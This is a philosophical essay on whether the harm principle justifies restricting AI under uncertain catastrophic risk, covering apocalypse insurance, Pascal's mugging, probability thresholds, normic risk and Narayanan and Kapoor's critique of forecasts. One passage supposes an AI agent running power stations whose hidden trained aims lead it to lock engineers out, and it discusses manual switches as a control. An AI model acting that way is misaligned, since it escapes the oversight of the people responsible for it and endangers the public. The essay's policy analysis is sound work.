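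An insurer could sell cover against extinction for almost nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Soares therefore proposes "apocalypse insurance", which developers would pay in advance to everyone they endanger. One critic pointed out that a policy that pays before the accident isn't really insurance. Soares thinks of it as a trade. An airline, for example, could in principle pay each householder under its flight paths a very small sum for the risk that a plane will crash on their house. If the risk is small enough and the payment large enough, both sides are better off.

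A commenter on the proposal estimated its cost. He took a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a forecasters' estimate that others dispute, and valued the world at 20 times its yearly economic product of about $100 trillion. That makes the world worth $2,000 trillion, and 0.38% of that is $7.6 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments, this is about $100 billion a year for the whole industry, or about $12 a year for each person alive. The commenter called his valuation a vast underestimate because it left out the value of human life. At a million dollars a life, eight billion people are worth four times his figure for the world, and the industry would owe about $400 billion a year.

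He was uneasy about what this method implied. Anybody whose activities had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. He was not sure whether that was absurd or he had poor intuitions about how large 1 in 25 million is.

Another critic objected that the scheme penalises people for predicted harm rather than harm they have caused. One reply is that imposing a risk already harms the person who bears it. The philosopher Joseph Bowen observes that theorising would be easier if risk were harmful, since many people think that harm helps to justify using power over others. But that convenience does not show that risk is a harm. A farmer exposed to a danger seems to have lost nothing if it never materialises and the farmer never learns of it.

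A better reply is that people already accept some use of force before any harm has happened. One defender of Soares's argument imagined a man who discovers that his neighbour has bought strychnine and has written in a diary about how to poison him. The man need not wait to be poisoned before using force. The example shows that prediction can sometimes justify coercion, but the diary makes the neighbour's plan almost certain, so the example gives much weaker support for billing a company over a 1 in 25 million chance of harm.

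The more serious objection is that the official who sets the price would have to guess the risk. Motor insurers can look up how often drivers crash, but there is no such record for AI destroying the world. If an official used 3.8% where the commenter used 0.38%, the yearly bill would rise from about $100 billion to about $1 trillion, and no court could easily show that the official was wrong. An official who disliked an industry could therefore set a price high enough to shut it down. Soares suggests that large real-money prediction markets might reveal the risk, but people who bet on extinction couldn't collect if they won, so the odds would be hard to trust.

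The payment is also less voluntary than the word "trade" implies. One commenter said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse at any price if he already had $50 million. If developers need everybody's agreement, one person who refuses at any price can stop them all, and if they don't, the state is forcing that person to accept the risk for a payment he would refuse. Developers could also try to pay with promises. A company might offer humanity 91% of the wealth from some future AI instead of 90%, call the extra 1% its premium, and carry on as before.

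Mill thought that taxing alcohol purely to make it harder to get differed only in degree from banning it, and needed the same justification. That counts against treating a charge as a way to avoid the harm principle, since a company that can't afford the premium must stop work just as it would under a ban. But Mill was defending drinkers, who mostly risk harming themselves, whereas a premium for endangering other people at least passes the first step of his test.

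Another defect of the premium is that it grows with the harm a model might do but takes no account of the good. A developer captures only part of the value of a cure for cancer, and patients get the rest, so it might be unable to pay for a risk that was well worth running. Feinberg's comparison avoids this problem because it includes the benefits to patients whether or not the company can charge for them. Soares did not offer the scheme as a finished policy. He doubts that any existing institution could run it, and he advocates a state-enforced international shutdown of AI development.

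### Pascal's mugging

The expected-harm view seems to justify too much. If a large enough harm can make up for any improbability, then anyone can justify anything by describing a large enough harm.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In a version that Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of extra happy days of life. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small Pascal thinks the chance is that the mugger will keep his word, the mugger can promise enough happy days that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

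The economist James Broughel argues in *Rules for Robots* that a straightforward cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation can lead a government to spend vast sums "chasing phantom risks", because almost any cost looks worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity. He complains that people sometimes use the threat of extinction to shut down debate about policy.

Suppose a ban on some model does as much harm as a thousand deaths, and that a quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. The ban is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a trillion. Somebody could claim that banning almost any new software would lower the chance by that much. The same argument would support imprisoning programmers if that lowered the chance by a little more.

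Some people make the problem worse by treating extinction as infinitely bad, or at least as something no amount of ordinary benefit could outweigh. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others have trouble when it is uncertain whether those reasons apply. They may become absurdly demanding, because the slightest chance of extinction would override everything else a government cares about, including schools and hospitals. Feinberg's rules don't require anyone to treat extinction this way.

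The Pascal's mugging objection also applies only to coercion justified by tiny probabilities, so Broughel would first have to show that the probability of catastrophe is tiny. A 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people comes to about 30 million expected deaths. Someone who believes that figure can reasonably fear the risk without counting quadrillions of future people.

Broughel would require regulators to supply more than the calculation. They should also show empirically that the problem exists and prove that their solution would work. He thinks these demands usually defuse the argument, and that where they don't, there may be good reasons to spend heavily on reducing the risk. The demand for a workable solution is fair, and Feinberg made much the same one. The demand for empirical evidence is harder to meet in the case of extinction, since nobody would survive to document it. Broughel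 expects early signs of trouble, which is plausible but not guaranteed. In any case, someone who wants to keep the expected-harm view needs a reply to the argument that doesn't abandon the calculation.

### Putting a ceiling on the stakes

The mugger succeeds because he can always raise his offer, so one reply is to cap it. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe can count for at most eight billion deaths. A ban that does as much harm as a thousand deaths must then lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8 million to be justified. If a quadrillion future people also counted, a reduction of one in a trillion would be enough.

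This is an improvement, but it leaves future people out of the sum, and many of those who worry about extinction do so mainly for their sake. Excluding them from a rule about harm to others is also odd. If a company buries waste that will poison a village in 150 years, it harms the villagers who die, although none of them is alive today. The ceiling's defender might answer that those villagers will exist and can suffer, whereas people whom extinction prevents from being born never exist to be harmed. That is a respectable position, but it implies that extinction is no worse than the deaths of eight billion people in a much larger population that survives.

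Someone who finds it absurd to ban a model over a chance as small as 1 in 8 million could set a lower ceiling and treat every disaster above, say, a billion deaths as equally bad. This would protect him from the mugger, but he would give no weight to deaths beyond the first billion. He would count a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone as 10 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 50 chance of killing a billion people as 20 million. If he could prevent only one of them, he would choose the second, although the first would kill four times as many people on average.

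### Ignoring minute probabilities

Another response is to disregard any probability below some very low level. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, describes similar cut-offs as widespread in American risk regulation. By his definition, an agency uses a cut-off whenever it must determine whether an outcome's probability is above or below a low threshold and the answer affects its choice.

Ignoring very small probabilities is attractive because nobody can run a life or a government while taking every conceivable disaster into account. A state that ignored chances below 1 in 10 million could dismiss Pascal's mugger without considering his claims.

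But wherever the line goes, nearly equal risks on either side of it will count very differently. With a line at 1 in 10 million, a 1 in 9 million chance of killing everyone counts as about 890 expected deaths, while a 1 in 11 million chance counts as none instead of about 730. Nobody can measure such probabilities nearly this accurately, so companies and regulators would spend their time arguing about which side of the line a model fell on.

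Small risks also add up. Suppose a thousand developers each release a model with a 1 in 20 million chance of killing everyone, and the risks are independent. A regulator who looks at each risk separately will ignore them all. Together they create about a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone, or 400,000 expected deaths. The regulator could look at the industry's total instead, but then a small laboratory might lose the right to release its model because of the other 999 developers' releases. The regulator would also have to decide which risks belong in the same total, and there is no obvious reason to include only risks from AI.

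A more serious problem is that anyone who responds this way gives up part of the expected-harm view. They accept that when the probability falls below the line, no harm is grave enough to justify coercion, which is what the threshold view holds. They disagree with its usual supporters only about where the line should be.

### Counting the dangers of coercion

The reply that best fits the harm principle is that coercion is dangerous too. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg counts the harmful side effects of enforcing a law as reasons against that law under the harm principle itself. If the reason for a law is to prevent harm, the harm it causes must be weighed against the harm it prevents.

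Broughel argues that AI restrictions might do harm in several ways. A pause might hold back careful developers while hostile states and terrorists carried on. Some people have proposed global surveillance to prevent AI catastrophes, and he warns that a global totalitarian regime would itself be an existential threat. He recommends comparing the risks that a policy reduces with those that it increases. Suppose a surveillance scheme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 1 in 80 million, which saves 100 expected lives. If it also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a tyrant takes over the system and kills 20 million people, that adds 200 expected deaths. The scheme therefore fails on the expected-harm view, even with both small probabilities counted in full.

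Edwards adds a reason why a law may be wrong even if it prevents more harm than it causes. The state itself inflicts the harm of punishment, at least some of it intentionally, whereas it merely fails to prevent the harm that other people do. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, a law that prevents 100 deaths and causes 90 may be disproportionate. He notes that some philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to states.

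An American case shows how the calculation can go wrong when judges leave these dangers out. In 1951 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It used a test from the judge Learned Hand, who asked whether the gravity of the evil, discounted by its improbability, justified restricting free speech. Because revolution was such a grave evil, its improbability did little to help the defendants. The formula has the same structure as Feinberg's first rule, but the Court gave too little weight to the harm of jailing people for what they taught.

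This reply also has a weakness, because it replaces one uncertain number with two, and the second is as easy to invent as the first. An opponent of regulation could say that a ban has a one in a trillion chance of preventing the discovery that would have saved humanity from an asteroid. By the mugger's reasoning, the state should then force companies to release models that they would rather withhold. The reply is much stronger when it relies on dangers that have occurred before. Governments have often turned surveillance and police powers against their own people, so the fear that they will do it again doesn't depend on an invented one in a trillion chance.

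The objection that coercion has its own dangers also works better against some restrictions than others. A worldwide surveillance system could plausibly do more harm than a minute risk from AI, but a duty to report test results could not, so even a fairly small chance of catastrophe might justify that duty. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected toll would be eight million deaths, and the dangers of coercion would have to be very large to outweigh it.

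Broughel himself accepts strict oversight when a devastating and irreversible harm is also "fairly likely". For example, he thinks the law could reasonably restrict access to software that would probably give people easy methods of producing dangerous pathogens. He requires the harm to be likely before he gives its severity this much weight, rather than multiplying probability by severity.

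## The threshold view: a risk must be definite enough before it counts

Broughel demands that a catastrophe be fairly likely, which brings him close to the threshold view. On this view, a risk that is too slight or too indefinite cannot justify coercion, however grave the harm. A follower of Mill might look for support in chapter IV of *On Liberty*, where Mill argues that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" when it does definite damage, or creates "a definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public. He contrasts this with "merely contingent" injury, which he thinks society can bear for the sake of freedom.

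### Four meanings of "definite"

By "definite", Mill could have meant that the harm is probable, that it is imminent, that people can specify how it would happen, or that they can trace it to one person's conduct. The choice matters for AI, as three imaginary cases show:

- **The power grid.** Tonight a company will put a barely tested AI agent in charge of a city's electricity. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will cut off the hospitals before morning.
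- **The virus.** Four companies have released models that can explain how to make a certain virus more deadly. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use one of them to start a pandemic within ten years, and nobody would be able to tell which.
- **The new system.** A company is building an AI system far more capable than any before it. Experts agree that there is a 1 in 5 chance that the company will lose control of it within ten years, but they cannot say what the system would then do.

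If "probable" means a chance of at least 1 in 100, the risks that count as definite are these:

| Meaning of "definite" | Power grid | Virus | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | No | No | Yes |
| Imminent | Yes | No | No |
| Specific | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traceable to one company | Yes | No | Yes |

Mill's own example, the policeman drunk on duty, fits traceability best. It comes just before the phrase about definite risk, which Mill introduces with "in short", as a summary. Most nights on a drunken policeman's beat are quiet, so harm is neither probable nor imminent, and nobody can say what crime he will fail to stop. But the danger comes from his own conduct, and he has a duty to stay sober.

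Mill contrasts definite risks with "contingent" injuries, such as the loss to society when someone neglects himself by drinking at home until he is no use to anybody. Mill says this conduct breaks no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the man himself. An opponent of AI restrictions could argue that the same description fits a developer whose model has not yet hurt anyone, in a country with no law about AI. However, Mill calls the loss from contingent injuries an "inconvenience", which is too mild a word for a pandemic, and he treats a definite risk to the public as enough without asking who the victims will be.

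So the phrase gives some support to requiring the state to connect the danger to the developer's conduct, but very little to requiring a minimum probability of harm, which would need a separate argument.

### Why anyone would want a threshold

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at some risk. A man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance of this at around one in billions, and assumes that making toast does not violate the neighbour's rights.

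The expected-harm view would also let the man use his toaster, because a ban on toasters would do more harm than it prevented. But his freedom would then depend on a calculation, and an official with different figures could take it away. Supporters of a threshold want him to be free without having to show that the benefit of using a toaster outweighs the risk. Mill gives them a good reason to want this when he warns that officials can truthfully connect almost any freedom with some crime.

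In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick raised the difficulty for people who believe in strong individual rights. He asked whether someone who creates a small chance of violating a right has already violated it. If so, the man with the toaster violates his neighbour's rights every morning. If not, the violation must begin at some higher probability, and it is hard to say which.

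The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that every risk, however small, infringes a right. He avoids forbidding everything by allowing people to infringe rights for good enough reasons, as when a dying man takes someone else's medicine. Smith replies that preferring toast to bread is hardly such a reason, and that rights matter little if that preference can override them.

Nozick suggested that activities such as mining and driving differ from Russian roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Smith doubts this. Making toast would not become as bad as Russian roulette if few people owned toasters, and Russian roulette would not become acceptable if a whole town played it every year. An AI company therefore cannot excuse a dangerous release just because everybody now uses AI.

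Smith also reports that Nozick thought it might be permissible to infringe rights to avert "catastrophic moral horror". A libertarian could use that exception to restrict a developer who had violated nobody's rights. But he would also need a threshold for how likely the horror must be before the exception applies.

### Rothbard's demand for an overt act

The American economist Murray Rothbard had a much stricter test. In Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, an excerpt from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*, he argues that people may use force only against an invasion of someone's person or property, or against a threat of invasion that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". The threat must be an overt act, such as pulling out a gun. An angry look from across the street or a mere risk is not enough.

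Rothbard feared that under a looser test, governments could use vague future threats to excuse any tyranny. Supporters of Prohibition in the 1920s argued that drink made people more likely to commit crimes, so banning it was a kind of self-defence. Rothbard says somebody could argue in the same way that people who skip their vitamins become irritable, that irritable people commit more crimes, and that the state should therefore make everyone take vitamins.

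He would surely say the same about a law that restricted AI models because they might help some unknown person commit a future crime. He thought each member of a crowd was free to refuse, so he did not hold a speaker responsible even for urging the crowd to burn and loot, unless the speaker was plotting with the rioters. Mill would let the law punish a man who inflames a mob outside a corn-dealer's house, so the two writers disagree even when the danger is imminent.

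Rothbard's test would not allow force to prevent loss of control either. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he quotes with approval the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who would allow defensive force in uncertain cases only against an overt act that is more than risky and is done with the specific intent to carry out a crime. A careless developer has no such intent, so nobody could use force to stop him.

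Rothbard was less forgiving once damage had occurred. In a case from the 1890s, a shopkeeper threatened by rioters shot a plain-clothes policeman who had come to help him. Rothbard thought the shopkeeper should pay, even if a reasonable man would have made the same mistake. By the same reasoning, a developer whose system wrecked a power station would presumably have to pay however careful he had been. But compensation cannot remedy extinction. The legal scholar Richard Epstein made a related complaint about libertarians who would keep America out of foreign conflicts until it faced a direct threat. *Rothbard on Self-Defense and War* (Gordon, 2014) reports his warning that by then "it may be too late". Similarly, others may not recognise the release of a pathogen as an attack until people start falling ill.

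Rothbard replies that the law cannot reduce risk overall and can only move it from one person to another. If people must wait for an overt act before they defend themselves, they are in more danger from attackers but less from nervous neighbours who mistake them for attackers. He is right that there is a trade-off, but the two sides need not balance. A law against tipping arsenic into a reservoir protects thousands of people and endangers hardly anyone. Rothbard denies that anybody can add up different people's risks, since he regards risk as subjective, but deaths are objective facts that people can count.

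He also objects to one group forcing another to bear its risks. He has in mind people who make others guarantee their incomes, but a farmer who has never used a chatbot could make the same complaint about AI developers.

Even this strict test needs a cut-off. An article on Econlib, an economics website, discusses the carbon dioxide that one person breathes onto another. Rothbard might say that the amount is too small to count as aggression. But then the owner of a polluting factory can say that his emissions are reasonable too, and libertarian principle gives no clear way to distinguish the two cases.

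### Is a risk itself a harm?

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) uses a case he calls Roulette to test whether a risk is itself a harm. While Target is asleep, her housemate, Shooter, plays one round of Russian roulette with the gun pointed at her. The gun does not fire, and Shooter never does it again. If Target finds out, she may be frightened or move house, but Bowen sets those effects aside to ask whether the risk alone made her life go worse.

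Claire Finkelstein argues that the risk did harm Target, because people want to be free of risk and Shooter frustrated that desire. Bowen replies that people normally want this only to avoid the harm itself. He compares a man who hopes for snow only so that he can go skiing. It snows, but he never goes, so getting the snow he wanted does him no good. Similarly, Target wanted to avoid the risk only so that she wouldn't be hit by a bullet, and she wasn't hit.

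John Oberdiek argues that risk takes away options. If someone hides a trap on a path, walkers lose the option of stepping there safely, even if none of them ever does. This is plausible for the path, but Target was asleep and not choosing anything, so it is hard to say which option Shooter took from her. Bowen adds that a baby has no autonomous choices to lose, yet playing Russian roulette with a baby would be just as wrong.

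In Bowen's most general argument, Anna has a 50% chance of a painful electric shock, Ben has a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. If the shock counts as 100 units of harm and the risk counts in proportion, Anna has suffered 150 units and Ben 125, yet they seem to have suffered equally. Finkelstein answers that when the shock comes, it absorbs the harm of the risk, so both have suffered 100. Bowen points out that the same shock would then have done them different amounts of damage, because Anna would be only 50 units worse off than if she had escaped it, while Ben would be 75 units worse off.

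Bowen's arguments are persuasive, at least for risks that the victim never learns about. He leaves open that Shooter acted wrongly, and suggests that people may have a right that others not make it easy for them to be harmed. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger even if it never falls, because a slight breeze would move it. Target's life was in danger in much the same way.

### Why the law can stop people who turn out to be lucky

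If risk is not a harm, the harm principle might seem to protect anyone whose recklessness happens to hurt nobody. Peter de Marneffe raises this objection to Andrew Jason Cohen in *Toleration and Freedom from Harm*, a review of Cohen's 2018 book of the same name. Cohen defends a version of Mill's principle and defines harm as a wrongful setback of someone's interests. A risky act that injures nobody sets back no interests, so it seems that the state may not forbid the act, however great the danger was.

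Cohen's version also permits "minimal policies" to prevent harm reliably, which might include laws against risky conduct. De Marneffe objects that Cohen does not define "minimal policies". If any law that lowers everyone's risk is acceptable, he argues, the state could ban alcohol, and Mill clearly opposed such a ban.

A principle about preventing harm has a better answer, because legislators act before anyone knows who will be lucky. Suppose 600 people each play one round of Russian roulette, aiming a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at a sleeping housemate. About 100 of the housemates will die. Nobody can write a law that forbids only the fatal shots, so a law that prevents the deaths must forbid all 600 rounds, including about 500 that would have hurt nobody. It must also apply to people like Shooter who turn out to be lucky, since otherwise it would deter only players who expect to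 lose.

Likewise, a state that requires tests before an AI model's release needs to show that the requirement prevents harm. It does not need to show that this particular model would have killed anyone, or that the public has already suffered by being at risk. This standard is consistent with Mill's own mention of "probability of damage", but it does not settle how great the probability must be. Without a threshold, the same reasoning could justify a ban on toasters, since that would also prevent a few deaths.

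### How surprising would the harm be?

Smith thinks philosophers have trouble finding the right threshold because they measure risk only by probability. Suppose the law sets the threshold at 1 in 500,000. Someone loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The chance of killing her is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. Yet most people would think a bystander may use force to stop him. With enough revolvers, the risk could be lower than the risk from making toast.

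The gunman's intentions do not explain the difference. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play this game for a slice of toast. Like the man with a working toaster, he wants only the toast, but a bystander may still stop him.

Smith explains the difference by how normal each harmful outcome would be. If the stranger dies, the death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and the fatal one was as normal a place for it as any other. If the neighbour dies because of the toast, the death does need a special explanation. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, the curtains were too close and the man had gone out. Smith calls this kind of risk "normic". It is high when the harm would be one of the normal results of the act, and low when the harm would need a special explanation. He proposes that people have a right not to be exposed to a high normic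 risk by others.

He offers a tentative reason why normality might matter. When a toaster fire kills somebody, the cook is not fully responsible, because the death is partly due to things outside his knowledge and control. The man with the revolver would be fully responsible, no matter how many revolvers he chose from.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a country's power stations. The company trained the agent by rewarding it for good results, and cannot look inside it to see what aims it has acquired. The agent has passed every test, but many aims would have produced the same behaviour. A few of those aims would lead it to lock out the engineers once it was in charge.

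Someone who thinks that training could just as easily have produced any of those aims will compare the agent to the revolver. On this view, the agent had to end up with some aim, so a lockout would need no special explanation, and the normic risk is as high as it can be even if the probability is 1 in a million. Someone who thinks that training reliably produces the intended aims will compare a lockout to the toaster fire, because both would need an explanation.

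Smith's approach therefore shifts the dispute from the probability of a blackout to how training works. This helps when there is no record from which to calculate the probability, although experts may disagree about training too. The approach also shows how the company could lower the normic risk. It could fit manual switches that the agent cannot disable and keep engineers on site who know how to use them. A blackout would then require an explanation of why both the switches and the engineers had failed.

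But normality is a poor guide on its own. It puts a 1 in 6 chance and a 1 in 600 billion chance at the same level if both come from a revolver, yet a legislator with limited money should deal with the 1 in 6 chance first. Smith thinks normality and probability are both legitimate ways of understanding risk, and that probability explains why the game is less bad with more revolvers. He also leaves room for a combined view, on which people have a right against high risks of either kind.

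### A thousand small risks

Small risks can add up even if the state ignores only minute probabilities, but with a higher threshold the total can be far larger. Suppose the state ignores any chance of catastrophe below 1 in 100, and companies release a thousand models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one. The state has no grounds to stop any of these releases, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

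The risks may not be independent. If any hidden flaw is common to all the models, they might all be dangerous or all be safe, and the total risk could be as low as 1 in 1,000, though a state can hardly assume that it is.

McCarthy gives an example in which a threshold seems to encourage people to spread risk. A man can secretly dump poison in either a pond or a river. If he uses the pond, which he shares with one neighbour, that neighbour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmed. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream has a 1 in a million chance. If the threshold lies between those figures, he violates a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet using the river will probably harm somebody, since the combined chance is again about 63%.

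Measuring risk by normality changes the result but does not solve the problem for AI. Smith points out that a high normic risk to a group is always a high normic risk to some member of it, so small normic risks never add up to a large one. Suppose people can only drink from the river by climbing a high fence. Each person's poisoning would then be abnormal, and so would the poisoning of anyone. Smith accepts that dumping the poison in the river might then violate nobody's right against risk, even if there is a 63% chance that someone will climb the fence and come to harm. He advises people who find this unacceptable to look beyond individual rights. A state that wants to prevent harm has to look beyond them, because it should care about a 63% chance of catastrophe however abnormal each possible catastrophe would be.

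The natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole activity. De Marneffe gives the example of wood fires, which in certain weather can make people ill when a whole town burns them, even though the smoke from any one fireplace may be too thin to hurt anybody. A law that bans fires on such days treats the town's smoke as one danger. Similarly, a legislature could treat all releases of powerful AI models as one activity and ask whether their combined risk exceeds 1 in 100. Companies would probably want it to count each model separately.

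A joint cap is a more exact version of this reply. If the combined risk must stay below 1 in 100 and each release carries a 1 in 1,000 risk, there is room for ten releases but not eleven. The eleventh company will rightly complain that its model is no more dangerous than the others, but a fisherman can say the same of his catch when the fleet has used up its quota, and few people think this entitles him to keep fishing. The state could also auction the ten places, or admit all thousand models on condition that each brings its risk down to about 1 in 100,000.

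Choosing the period a joint cap should cover is harder. A cap of 1 in 100 per year still allows about a 63% chance of catastrophe over a century. A cap for all time would prevent this, but ten early releases could use up the whole allowance and leave none for later generations. Any joint cap also gives up part of a threshold's appeal, which was that a person could do something like use a toaster because his own risk was small.

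### Is any cut-off arbitrary?

The arbitrariness of an exact threshold is a weak objection by itself. Nobody can give a good reason for putting the line at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 90 or 1 in 110. But people don't suddenly become wise when they turn eighteen either, and the law still needs a voting age. A fixed age is better than letting officials decide who seems mature. With a published threshold, developers would similarly know where they stand, and it would be harder for an official to invent a danger.

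A badly placed threshold for catastrophe, however, could do far more damage than a badly placed voting age, which makes a sensible seventeen-year-old wait only a year. If the threshold were 1 in 100, the state could act on a 1.1% chance of a thousand deaths (11 expected deaths) but not on a 0.9% chance of killing all eight billion people (72 million expected deaths).

A supporter of the threshold could lower it as the harm gets worse, perhaps to 1 in a million for extinction. This would avoid the worst results, but it concedes the main idea of the expected-harm view. The threshold would then only exclude risks below some minimum probability, much like the minimum that some people adopt to avoid Pascal's mugging.

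A defender of the threshold could instead keep the line at 1% and reply that a figure like 0.9% is only a guess when it refers to human extinction. Many people probably like thresholds because such figures are guesses, but that is a reason to distrust the estimate, not to ignore a risk of that size. Suppose a mining company planned to bring an asteroid into orbit around the Earth, and astronomers had carefully calculated a 0.9% chance that it would hit the planet and kill everyone. Hardly anybody would say that the state must let the company go ahead because the chance is below 1%.

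## The burden lies on those who would restrict AI

The astronomers in the asteroid example could defend their 0.9% estimate because they can measure where an asteroid is and calculate where it will go. Nobody can defend an estimate for an AI catastrophe that well. Whether a company may release its model can therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof, and many writers place it on whoever wants the restriction.

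### The presumption of liberty

The argument starts from Mill's claim that every restraint is an evil in itself. Anyone who proposes to do something bad to another person owes that person a good enough reason, so those who would restrict AI must give developers one. If the evidence for their reason is inconclusive, they have not done this, and the restriction fails without the developer having to show anything. Mill drew much the same conclusion in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), where he put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict liberty.

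Putting the burden on developers would also be impractical. A developer cannot prove that nobody will ever use his model to hurt someone, just as a publisher cannot prove that no reader of a chemistry textbook will ever make a bomb. If they had to prove such things, they could release nothing. Officials who needed no proof, meanwhile, could abuse the power to prevent crime, as Mill feared.

On the expected-harm view, the presumption requires the state to show that there is a real risk of a certain size, but not to prove that a catastrophe will happen. The state may not assume the risk and wait for the company to disprove it. Similarly, police who clear a railway station because of a suspicious parcel don't have to show that it contains a bomb, but they should be able to say what made it suspicious.

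People also disagree about how strong the presumption is. Suppose a law would delay every powerful model by a year, and the evidence gives a 60% chance that the delay would prevent a thousand deaths on balance and a 40% chance that it would cause a thousand. That evidence is enough to justify the law if the presumption only breaks ties, but not if it is as strong as the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. The stronger presumption protects developers better, but few laws about medicines or power stations could overcome it.

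### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, apply a presumption of this kind to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before preparing. Unlike a gambler acting on a tip, a government that acts on a forecast has to explain it to the public. They argue that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

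They then look at three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic.

Induction relies on similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. Suggested reference classes for extinction by AI include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can use these to estimate how likely developers are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

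Deduction relies on a theory of how the event would come about. Asteroids are an exceptional case in which scientists have one. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to work out how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to try to predict how much computing power a human-level system would need, but even a correct answer wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

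The only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgment. Forecasters' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so a government would need to know which forecasters to trust. A good record in predicting elections is only weak evidence that someone can predict this, because the subjects are so different.

Even a long record would not reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. She therefore overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, her rule changes only about one forecast in a hundred, and even then it has little effect on her score. With a floor of ε, the average gap between the two forecasters'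 scores is about ε² under the usual logarithmic scoring rule, and the number of forecasts needed to distinguish that gap from noise is about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million for a floor of 0.01.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for suspecting underestimates less persuasive, and they set them aside because advocates of restrictive laws rely on high estimates and must therefore defend them. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates.

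The objection to the probability estimates is strong, but it would not by itself protect a developer from restriction, because someone who distrusts every estimate could decide that the state should be more careful. The argument also needs the principle that controversial beliefs cannot justify restrictions. That principle goes beyond Mill, who never said that reasonable people must agree about a danger before the law may act on it. It is closer to the view of the American philosopher John Rawls, who thought citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons that others could reasonably accept, including undisputed scientific findings.

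The principle can forbid sensible precautions when the facts are disputed. In 1854 the London doctor John Snow persuaded parish officials to take the handle off a water pump in Soho because he believed the water was spreading cholera. Most medical authorities blamed foul air, so a resident who wanted the water could reasonably have rejected Snow's theory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that Snow had found that many of the dead had drunk from that pump, and that residents could walk to another one. Both answers are good, but they make the decision depend on the quality of the evidence and how much the restriction burdens people, not just on whether reasonable people disagree.

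### From a flat rule to a sliding scale

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the same two authors published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, restates the argument. "Normal" here means that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society gradually and remain under human control. The paper repeats that the state must justify restrictions on freedom. It argues that requiring a licence to build models is such a restriction, while spending public money on defences against AI attacks is not. It adds that nobody can reliably predict the effects of the restrictions either, or even say whether they would raise or lower the risk.

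The essay also defines a "speculative" risk as one whose level might turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the risk of nuclear war, which more observation is unlikely to resolve. They class a catastrophe from an AI system with the wrong aims as speculative because research may show that it depends on false assumptions.

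This is a good reason to do the research, but not a reason to ignore the risk until it is done. Astronomers also knew which measurements would settle whether the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, whereas AI researchers disagree about what evidence would settle whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* lists three features of such action: it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, it falls on people not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

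This position is more flexible than the one they took in 2024. They now say explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted, and they place voluntary testing before release low on the scale. Their second mark resembles Mark Tunick's reading of Mill, that the law should pursue the attacker and not the toolmaker, but they treat it as a reason to require a higher standard of proof rather than as a bar to restrictions.

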